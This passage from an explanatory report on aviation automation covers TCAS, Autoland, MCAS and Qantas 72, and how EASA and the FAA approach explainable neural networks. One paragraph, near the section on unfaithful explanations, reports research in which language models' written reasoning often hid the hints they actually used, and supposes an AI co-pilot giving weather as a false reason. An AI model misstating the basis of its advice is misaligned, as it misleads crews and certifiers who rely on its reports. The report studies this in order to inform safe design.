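| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the TCAS advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know about either aircraft's advisory, and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

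The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. It also found that the rules and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had two conflicting instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them.

After the accident, ICAO and national authorities decided that TCAS would take precedence over controllers, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). Crews therefore do not have to work out which instruction is better. Engineers also improved the TCAS software. Version 7.1, mandatory on larger civil aircraft in Europe since December 2015, is better at reversing an advisory when one of the aircraft moves the wrong way.

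### How often pilots follow the instruction

Pilots don't follow TCAS reliably, even though the rule is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 resolution advisories in a year of European radar data. By a strict measure, pilots had followed only 38 per cent of the advisories after eight seconds and were doing the opposite in 34 per cent.

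The strict measure is unfair to some pilots, because an aircraft that is climbing fast when it gets a "level off" may still be climbing eight seconds later even if its pilot reacted at once. A second measure allowed for the standard five-second reaction and the aircraft's acceleration. By that measure, 55 per cent of responses were correct, 31 per cent were in the right direction but too weak, and only 1 per cent were in the opposite direction. For climb and descend advisories, at most about a third of responses were correct by either measure.

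Weak responses to an advisory seem to leave less vertical separation between aircraft. By the strict measure, pilots correctly followed a descend advisory in four close encounters, and the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically. The average was 295 feet in the 12 encounters where pilots responded too weakly, and 60 feet in the two where they did the opposite of the advisory. These samples are very small, but the pattern is what would be expected from the geometry.

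Pilots often ignore an advisory because they think they know better. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which pilots hadn't followed 15 per cent of advisories. The main reason, given for 45 per cent of these, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other aircraft may be about to manoeuvre in response to its own advisory.

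Pilots sometimes have information that TCAS lacks. TCAS has no access to the altitude selected on the autopilot, so a fast climb towards 34,000 feet may look like a collision course with an aircraft at 35,000, even though the autopilot is about to level off. In the radar study, 65 per cent of advisories were "level off" advisories. But pilots can't reliably tell within a few seconds which advisories they could safely ignore. A better solution, from Airbus, is to have the autopilot slow the climb or descent after a traffic advisory if the aircraft is nearly at its selected altitude. This often makes the resolution advisory unnecessary.

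### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Airbus also developed a mode in which the autopilot flies the advisory itself. Airbus Safety First's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* explains that a traffic advisory arms this mode and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then climbs or descends slightly faster than the minimum required. When the conflict is over, it returns to the selected altitude at 1,000 feet a minute. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can take over at any time.

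Crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisories on more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. This shows that crews accept the automatic mode, but not that they would notice if it went wrong. In a simulation study, the SESAR Joint Undertaking found that automatic responses improved safety significantly if they began within four seconds, regardless of how many pilots would otherwise have complied.

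*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that automatic response increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance in a "crossing climb", in which the aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Perhaps some pilots disconnected the autopilot because it seemed to be flying them towards the other aircraft. If so, the pilots' ability to intervene made the outcome worse when the correct manoeuvre looked dangerous.

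*Automatic airborne collision avoidance systems*, a paper by the pilots' federation IFALPA, sets conditions for such systems rather than rejecting them. One is that pilots must be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance on their displays. This is more permissive than IFALPA's later joint paper on AI, which says the pilot should start every action. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because the Airbus mode contains no AI. But they suggest that pilots will accept a machine that acts first if its rules are simple and the pilots can stop it.

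### Systems that act when nobody responds

A system can't get approval from an unconscious pilot. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus. Both pilots misunderstood the warnings and passed out. The autopilot kept the plane flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

#### Automatic emergency descent

Some newer aircraft can descend by themselves after a loss of cabin pressure. On several Gulfstream business jets, a cabin-pressure warning above 40,000 feet triggers the descent if the autopilot is on. The system cuts the engines to idle, turns the aircraft 90 degrees left to leave the airway, and takes it down at close to maximum speed to 15,000 feet, where the pilots have a better chance of recovering. The A350's version gives the crew time to respond before it starts.

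Starting the descent immediately makes sense at these heights because pilots may have only seconds of useful consciousness. A false warning would usually waste fuel and cause some discomfort, and pilots who are awake can disconnect the autopilot. The descent still carries some risk because the aircraft may pass through altitudes used by other traffic without clearance, and some mountains are higher than 15,000 feet.

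#### Garmin Autoland

If the pilot is incapacitated, someone or something still has to land the aircraft after an emergency descent, and Garmin Autoland can do this. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper aircraft.

Autoland selects an airport within range based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel. It flies there, avoiding high ground and bad weather on the way, sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts its plans to controllers in a synthetic voice. The cockpit screens show passengers what is happening. Autoland then flies the approach, lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can cancel it with the autopilot's disconnect button.

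Garmin Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. King Air Magazine reports that the 1984 aircraft had been fitted with Autoland ten months earlier. The plane lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated automatically, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test*. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers (ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025)).

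But the two pilots, who had no passengers, were conscious. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on. The operator said they had been dealing with cloud, icing, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. The operator also said the system was all-or-nothing, so the pilots couldn't use only parts of it and fly the rest themselves. The aircraft landed safely.

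Autoland's radio messages wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". The mistake did little harm because the pilots could have cancelled the landing at any point and had a good reason not to. At 23,000 feet they would also probably have had several minutes of useful consciousness, so the system could safely have waited a short time for them to respond. One success is little evidence that the system is reliable, but it shows that a system can act first and still let the pilot override it.

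### The F-16's last-second rescue

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or become disoriented and fly into the ground. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system repeatedly calculates the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the pull-up would only just clear the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

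In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived at supersonic speed. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and kept flying. The system has saved more than ten pilots.

The system's designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system they found a nuisance. The system also activates late to avoid interfering. By then, a conscious pilot who had seen the ground would already have pulled up, so the absence of a pull-up is good evidence that something is wrong. However, activating late leaves almost no margin for error in the map or the aircraft's position.

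Pilots can override the manoeuvre. It would be hard to copy on an airliner because a pull-up at five times gravity would injure passengers and exceed the load the aircraft is designed for, whereas a fighter pilot is strapped in and trained for high loads.

### MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the tailplane to push the nose down. MCAS could move the tailplane up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds.

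The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software used only one at a time. If the reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they let go if the reading was still high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Boeing expected a crew to treat a malfunction like any other runaway of the tailplane and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

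On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft by switching off power to the tailplane's motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. So pilots could stop MCAS, but only if they worked out in time which switches to use.

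Boeing told airlines about MCAS after that crash. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tailplane by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on to move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots need to know about a system and also have a way to stop it that works in the conditions it creates.

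Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. The FAA cleared it to return in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each steep-angle event, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must practise handling its failure in a simulator. The US Congress also passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew.

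### Qantas flight 72

Using several sensors reduces the risk of acting on false data but doesn't remove it. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false readings. Some gave the angle of attack as about 50 degrees when the true value was around two.

Airbus's engineers had planned for spikes like this. When one occurred, the flight computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike arrived just as that period ended, and the computers accepted it. The flight protections then pitched the nose down sharply, as if the aircraft were about to stall. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft didn't respond.

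The aircraft fell 650 feet before the pilots recovered. It pitched down again, less violently, less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them because they weren't wearing seat belts. Australian investigators found no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. EASA ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for shutting off a faulty unit, and Airbus redesigned how the computers handled spikes.

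The protections had probably prevented stalls on other flights, so the accident doesn't show that they should have waited for a pilot's consent. But a pilot can prevent harm by reversing a system's action only if there is time to do so, and here the injuries happened within seconds, before the captain's correction could help.

### When acting first makes sense

The cases differ in how much time there is, how reliably the system detects the danger, and what the pilot can do about a mistake.

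| System | Time before it is too late | Main evidence used | How a pilot can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus automatic TCAS response | Usually 15 to 35 seconds | Transponder replies | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Automatic emergency descent | Seconds to minutes | Cabin pressure | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Garmin Autoland | Usually minutes | Lack of response or cabin pressure | Press one button |
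| F-16 Auto GCAS | Almost none | Terrain map and position | Override it |
| MCAS in 2018 | Seconds | One angle-of-attack sensor | Trim against it repeatedly, or cut power to the tailplane motor |
| A330 protections in 2008 | Seconds | Three angle-of-attack readings and a filter | No immediate way |

A short deadline is the strongest reason for a system to act before informing the pilot, but it isn't enough on its own. MCAS and the A330's protections also guarded against dangers that can develop in seconds, and on these flights they acted when no such danger existed.

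The probability that a detection is real depends on how rare the danger is as well as on the sensor. Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alarms if real danger is rare enough, and the same is true of alerts to a remote supervisor. Comparing independent sensors helps most when false alarms would otherwise outnumber real ones.

The pilot's extra information is a reason to ask first only if the pilot can use it in time. The King Air's pilots knew they were conscious, but a pilot who thinks the aircraft ahead is the one TCAS is warning about may be mistaken. If designers can give the system the missing information, as Airbus did with the selected altitude, they don't have to rely on the pilot's judgement.

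EASA's levels describe some of these differences by analogy. Ordinary TCAS resembles Level 1B, since the pilot carries out the advice, and the automatic version resembles Level 2A. Autoland resembles Level 3B if everyone on board is unconscious, but a pilot who is awake can cancel it. MCAS is hard to place because Level 2 depends on a human who can monitor the system, and pilots who didn't know MCAS existed couldn't monitor it.

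### A worked comparison

A simple calculation combines these conditions. Let *e* be the chance that the system's action is wrong, and *d* the chance that asking the pilot makes a right action too late, which can also include cases where the pilot wrongly refuses. If the system asks first, the pilot stops a wrong action before it happens with probability *c*. If the system acts first, the pilot recovers from a wrong action with probability *r*. Let *L* be the average loss from a late action, and *W* the loss from a wrong action that the pilot neither stops nor recovers from.

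Asking first has an expected loss of (1 − e) × d × L from late actions, plus e × (1 − c) × W from wrong ones. Acting first has an expected loss of e × (1 − r) × W. Subtracting one from the other shows that acting first is better when:

(1 − e) × d × L > e × (c − r) × W

The left side is the loss from delay, and the right side is the benefit of having the pilot check beforehand instead of correcting afterwards. All the numbers below are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

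| | Traffic conflict | Diversion to Cologne | MCAS in 2018 | MCAS redesigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e, action is wrong | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| d, asking makes it too late | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c, pilot stops it beforehand | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| r, pilot recovers afterwards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| L, loss if late | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| W, loss if wrong | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
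| Cost of delay | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Benefit of checking first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 140 | 0.1 |
| Better choice | Act first | Ask first | Ask first | Act first |

In the traffic conflict, asking the pilot first is often too slow, and a pilot with a few seconds to think isn't much better at stopping a mistake than at correcting it. In the diversion, the crew has an hour of fuel, so the delay from asking does almost no harm, and a check beforehand catches more errors. If the crew could recover from 70 per cent of bad diversions instead of 50, the benefit of checking would fall to 0.1, nearly the same as the harm from delay. A diversion is easy to reverse if the pilots notice the problem soon enough.

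The original MCAS relied on one sensor, which raises *e*. The loss from a late action is small, because MCAS was there mainly to correct how the aircraft handled, while a wrong action can destroy the aircraft. Repeated activation lowers *r*, since a pilot who has a 98 per cent chance of countering each activation has only about a 67 per cent chance of countering 20 in a row. The redesign makes wrong actions rarer and easier to overcome, which is enough to change the answer from asking first to acting first. For MCAS, asking first would mean warning the pilots without moving the tailplane.

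If the pilot is unconscious, *d* is 1 and *c* and *r* are both zero, so under the formula, acting first is better whenever the action has any chance of being right. It can be hard to tell whether the pilot is unconscious, but a brief request for a response is a simple test if there is time for one.

Nobody has reliable values for most of the inputs to this calculation. It also treats the pilot's abilities as fixed, although both *c* and *r* can fall if pilots trust a system too much as it becomes more reliable. The calculation is mainly useful for making manufacturers state their assumptions, such as a four-second pilot response to MCAS, so that regulators can ask for evidence.

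### What the pilot needs to be told

A system at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale always informs the pilot, but an accurate message can still be useless. The Lion Air pilots had a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, none of which indicated that software was moving the tailplane.

A useful message describes what the system is doing, what prompted it and how to stop it. "Nose-down trim: high angle of attack, sensors disagree" would have helped the crew identify the fault. The message should also indicate whether the system will act again, since a pilot who thinks the problem is over may relax just before the next activation. If there is time for only a few words, the action and how to stop it should come first, followed by the reason later.

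The pilot also needs to know when the system has finished. TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and the Airbus autopilot then changes to an ordinary mode shown on the pilots' displays. Without such a signal, the pilot and the system might both control the aircraft at once, or neither might.

Pilots need much of the information before the flight. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* calls for pilots to understand how the system decides when to issue an advisory, including that it uses time instead of distance. A pilot who already knows how the system works can understand a one-word instruction. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no such preparation for MCAS before the first crash.

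Controllers need to know too, because they may otherwise give instructions that conflict with the manoeuvre. Pilots responding to an advisory should report only their callsign and "TCAS RA", without the direction, because TCAS may reverse it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after the advisory and 13 seconds before the collision. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically, though EUROCONTROL notes that ICAO has published no procedures for using them. Pilots still have to make the radio call, which they can do only when they have time.

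## Whether a system must be explainable before it is certified

After the 737 MAX crashes, engineers could find the rule that kept moving the tailplane and rewrite it. After Qantas flight 72, they could find the 1.2-second window that had let a false reading through. A trained neural network contains no such rule. It turns a camera image into an answer through a huge number of additions and multiplications by numbers called weights, which are set during training. Regulators therefore have to decide whether a developer must explain how a network reaches its answers before it can be approved, or whether other evidence is enough.

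### Where the tracing stops

In a conventional project, engineers start with a requirement for the whole aircraft, such as warning the crew about a vehicle on the runway, and work down to the code, justifying each step by the one before. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that training a network interrupts this sequence. The last requirement in the sequence is the network itself, and nobody can show that its weights meet the requirement to detect a vehicle. Engineers can still verify in the usual way that the computer runs the network correctly.

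The frozen neural networks that EASA accepts normally give the same answer to the same image. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore misleading, at least for these models, when it argues that neural networks also break the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The difficulty is that engineers can't predict from the requirement how a network will answer for an image they haven't tried.

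Failure analysis has the same problem. An engineer can list the ways a pump can fail, such as leaking, seizing or losing power. But a neural network can overlook white vans on wet concrete without any part being broken, and the FAA warns that such behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

An explanation could reveal some of these faults. If every van in the training photographs was yellow, the network may have learned to detect yellow rather than vans, and it would still pass a test on more photographs from the same airport. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanation to inspecting a structure, because an explanation can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on coincidences. It concedes that a perfect model wouldn't need explaining, but a developer would first have to show that the model was close to perfect, which is hard to do by testing.

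### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of flying T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, a developer has to fly without a failure for so long that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same:

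e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to accumulate them. One failure during that time would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would normally restart the count, because the new weights could fail in new ways.

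Less serious failures need far less testing. A failure rated "major" is allowed once in 100,000 hours, so 300,000 hours without one would be enough, and 100 aircraft could fly those in a year. For a "hazardous" failure, the figure is 30 million hours. EASA currently limits supervised learning to assurance level C, where extensive flight testing is still practical, although EASA doesn't give that as its reason.

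The figure of three billion hours also assumes that any failure of the network is catastrophic. A runway detector matters only when a vehicle is on the runway. If that happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and every missed vehicle causes a crash, the detector can miss one vehicle in 10,000 and still meet the one-in-a-billion target. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would show this. If an independent ground radar catches 99 per cent of the vehicles that the detector misses, 300 encounters without a miss would be enough.

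Those encounters have to be independent and typical of real service. Thirty thousand frames from a video of one van count as little more than one encounter, and the radar's independence needs its own evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) correctly makes the broader objection that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a large range of possible inputs. But certifiers require dangerous errors to be rare enough, not every answer to be correct, and a good backup can reduce the amount of testing needed by a factor of a hundred.

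### The two kinds of explanation EASA asks for

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want to examine the model's inner workings and may have months to do so. Pilots and controllers need operational explainability because they may have only seconds to judge whether to rely on a result.

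Issue 02 contains 19 objectives on explainability. The table groups the main ones.

| Subject | What the applicant should do |
| --- | --- |
| Need and method | Identify who needs an explanation, what for, and which methods will provide it |
| Confidence | Have the system indicate how confident it is, based on measurements or calculated uncertainty |
| Design conditions | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the range and distribution for which performance is guaranteed |
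| Records | Record what investigators need to reconstruct the system's behaviour and its interactions with the crew |
| Content | Give clear reasons that help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| Level of detail | Match the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
| Timing | Decide when to give the explanation, and offer more on request |
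| Validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid |
| Warning | Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to respond, and train them to do so |

EASA suggests that an explanation include the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the sources of its data and any trade-off between risk and cost. Its example for timing is a system that can lower the landing gear. The crew should know beforehand, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies, but in an emergency the explanation can come afterwards. EASA also counts training as "latent" explainability, since pilots who have learned how a system works can work out many of the reasons for its actions themselves.

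EASA notes that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with less trust may ask for more detail. A designer who adjusted explanations to match would explain the least to pilots who trust the system too much, even though they most need a prompt to check it.

EASA also says little about the validity of explanations. The objective is one sentence long, and EASA proposes no way of meeting it, although it gives a page or more of advice on detail and timing. An explanation can be clear, brief and well timed but still misdescribe what the network did.

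EASA's first set of proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, covers many of the same topics. EASA told the aviation training publisher Halldale that explaining a system in operation is key to ensuring that operators understand its limits and can intervene safely. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal addresses uncertain outputs and behaviour on data outside the intended conditions. Organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The European Cockpit Association wants a stricter rule and told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for aviation.

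### What the pilot, the certifier and the investigator receive

Suppose the airliner descending towards a runway with a van on it now has a Level 1B system, which recommends a go-around. The pilots have about 16 seconds between decision height and touchdown. If an explanation takes five seconds to read, the aircraft descends about 60 feet in that time. The pilot therefore needs little more than "Go around, vehicle on runway" and an outline of the van on the camera image. The outline is a good explanation because the pilot can compare it with the view outside.

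Low sun might put the camera outside the conditions it was designed for. The crew should be told this much earlier, preferably before they start the approach. At 1,000 feet they would have more than 80 seconds left before landing. The message "Runway detection unavailable: sun glare" would stop them from assuming that the runway was clear because the system was silent.

A certifier needs to know what makes the network report a van. An engineer can take an image in which the network found a van, then erase the van but leave its shadow. If the network still reports a van, it is relying on the shadow. The engineer can then add vans of other colours, or move the van to a part of the runway that rarely appeared in the training images. These tests are more convincing than a picture highlighting the parts of the image the network appeared to rely on, because each test changes the input and shows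 the effect on the output.

Suppose the system misses the van and the aircraft hits it. EASA wants the recorder to preserve the inputs and outputs in order, show where communication between the system and the crew broke down, and keep its data for a long time without power. Because the model is frozen, investigators could feed the recorded images into an exact copy and should get the same outputs. They could then vary the glare until the model detected the van. Investigators can't rerun a pilot's decisions this way, and they couldn't tell from the Air France 447 recordings whether the pilot flying was following the flight director. Rerunning the model might not show why its weights produced the error, but it could identify the conditions in which the error recurs.

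A diversion adviser can give a fuller explanation, because the crew has more time to read it. It might show Cologne as its first choice, with the weather, the distance and the fuel left on landing, and list Stuttgart as "excluded: closed, notice issued 14:10". A captain who has heard that Stuttgart has reopened can then spot the mistake. The adviser should also show whether its ranking includes the airline's cost of rebooking passengers, because a captain can't act as an independent check on the airline if the airline's preferences are hidden in the advice.

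### Explanations that don't match the model

The best-known case against explaining a network after the fact is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). The explanation is usually a simpler account that approximates the network. If it matched the network in every case, it could replace the network; otherwise it is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. Rudin would instead use models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

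Rudin's argument works well for the diversion adviser. Pilots already understand fuel, distance, runway length and weather, so engineers could build a points score from these and show how they calculated each airport's total. Her argument is harder to apply to the runway camera, because a single pixel means nothing and the system has to identify a van from many pixels together. Rudin points to image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from training. A pilot or certifier could then see which earlier vans the new object resembled. But the model would still have learned how to measure resemblance, which is difficult to inspect.

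EASA lists saliency maps among the possible methods for explaining image models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that depended on that learning should have changed completely. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they mainly reflected features of the image such as edges. A certifier could learn very little about the network from such a map, even if it outlined an object clearly.

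Explanations in plain language can be unfaithful too, which matters for the virtual co-pilot that EASA imagines at Level 2B. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave language models questions with hints to the answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but a fluent reason is not enough evidence that the model used it. A virtual co-pilot might recommend Cologne because the airline usually goes there, but give the weather as its reason.

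People do this as well, like the pilots in the false-fire experiments who remembered signs of a fire that they had never seen. Aviation nevertheless licenses pilots based on training, tests and supervision, without understanding their brains, which is a fair objection to demanding a complete explanation from a machine. But examiners have long experience of how pilots fail. The case for examining how a trained network works is also stronger because a flaw in it affects every aircraft that carries it, while a pilot's odd habit affects only that pilot's flights.

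### What people do with the reasons

Explanations help people only if they use them to tell good advice from bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, tested this outside aviation, on people judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Participants did better with AI advice and an indication of its confidence than without help. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

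The participants were online workers rather than pilots, who know much more about the subject of the advice and have more to lose. The experiment with ice-detection displays is closer to cockpit conditions. It tested instructor pilots, who did better when they could see the system's changing confidence. Neither experiment shows that more explanation is always better, and both suggest that a well-measured confidence level may be more useful than a written explanation.

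*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how air traffic controllers examined the reasons behind two programs' decisions. The controllers commented aloud as they watched the programs direct simulated traffic. "Hawk" follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. "Falcon" calculates the most efficient plans for several aircraft together. Both displayed the aircraft that had influenced a decision, and Falcon also drew its planned routes.

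The display helped controllers diagnose mistakes. They could see that Hawk was too cautious when it treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The gap was closing at only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". In another case, they couldn't tell why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that they would have returned to its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but said there was "a lot to interpret".

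Procter and colleagues found that seeing a program's reasons let controllers decide whether to trust it, and they often decided not to. Some of the programs' decisions were clear and safe but fell short of the controllers' professional standards. This is a good result, because explanations should make trust more accurate, not increase it. But the findings are preliminary and come from comments by controllers who were watching traffic, not handling it. The study therefore doesn't measure whether the displays would improve decisions or add to the workload on a busy shift. Neither program is a neural network, so the study also doesn't address the difficulty of explaining neural networks, which worries certifiers most.

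The same question is still open for advisory systems that use machine learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes one that combines trial-and-error learning with an explanation layer. A convincing trial would compare how often controllers follow the system's wrong advice with and without explanations.

### Assurance without a full explanation

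A developer who can't fully explain a network can still control how it is built, restrict where it operates and limit the damage it can do.

#### Learning assurance

Conventional software assurance relies on a disciplined process to remove errors, and learning assurance applies the same idea to data and training. Developers first define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the learned component has to work. They collect and label data to cover those conditions and keep separate sets for training and testing. After training, they measure performance on unseen data, estimate how much worse it could be in service, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can alter its behaviour.

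EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability and says that explanation is impractical without confidence in a system's performance. This reverses the usual demand that explanation come first. EASA's order makes sense, because a detector that misses a third of all vans would be unacceptable even if its developers could explain clearly why it misses them.

Showing that the data cover the conditions is the hard part. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes, then checking that each box has data and that the system performs stably in it. For a runway camera, the conditions might include distance, height, sideways position, the sun's height and direction, visibility, rain, runway width, surface and lighting. Ten conditions, each divided into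 ten ranges, make ten billion boxes. Engineers can merge boxes and exclude impossible combinations, but they still can't collect photographs for every box that remains.

The engineers might also leave a condition that matters out of their description. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that such a description is complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing. Engineers can't list a hazard they haven't thought of, but an explanation can help by revealing that the network responds to something they didn't list.

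#### Mathematical proof

For small networks, software can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites Reluplex, a program that researchers used to check ten properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was that the network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. A proof is stronger evidence than a test because it also covers inputs nobody tried.

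Those networks take only a handful of numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance, speed and direction, while a camera image contains millions. Engineers also can't easily write down what they want to prove about images, since no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a van.

Collision avoidance also has the advantage of a table of right answers, which doesn't exist for detecting vans on runways. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses this table of precalculated advice, but it is difficult to fit on current avionics. A neural network can compress the table but introduces errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes a "Safety Net", a hybrid design that saves memory while keeping the data correct. Engineers can guarantee this without understanding the network's weights, because they can compare the network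 with every entry in the table and correct the ones it gets wrong.

#### Monitors and backups

A runtime monitor checks a learned system during flight. Engineers write the monitor as conventional software, so they can trace and test it in the usual way. When the learned system proposes an action, the monitor compares it with fixed limits. If the action falls outside them, a simpler backup takes over. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes this kind of architecture, with traditionally developed monitors that "bound the overall system behaviour".

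For the diversion adviser, the monitor could reject any airport that is closed, has too short a runway or is out of range with the available fuel. It would have rejected Lisbon in the Munich experiment if it had the closure notice. The monitor would prevent these disastrous choices, but the network could still choose poorly among the remaining airports.

A monitor for the runway camera is harder to write. It can check that the camera is working, that the light is within limits and that the runway's apparent position agrees with satellite navigation, but to check that the runway is empty it would have to detect vehicles itself, which is the problem engineers needed a neural network to solve. It could use a different sensor for this, such as radar. Checking that the inputs fall within the design conditions only partly replaces detection, because the sun's height, the rain and the distance might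 each be normal even though their combination never appeared in the training data.

The FAA lists questions that still need research about systems with a backup that can take over. One is why the backup shouldn't be the main system if it can guarantee safety. Often the reason is that the backup is safe but not very useful. For example, an aircraft that goes around whenever its camera is uncertain would avoid a van on the runway, but it might never land in poor light. Going around also stops being safe when fuel runs low, so engineers have to show that the backup works in the situations where it would take over.

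### What the authorities require so far

The FAA puts much less weight on explanation than EASA does. In its roadmap, the FAA says that conventional methods assume a designer "can explain every aspect of the system design", and that this assumption doesn't readily extend to AI. But it mentions the explainability of AI systems only as a subject for research. Its existing rules require equipment to perform its function without unacceptable hazards, and it expects them to be adequate for learned models, with new methods for showing compliance. It says developers should start with functions whose failure would do little harm.

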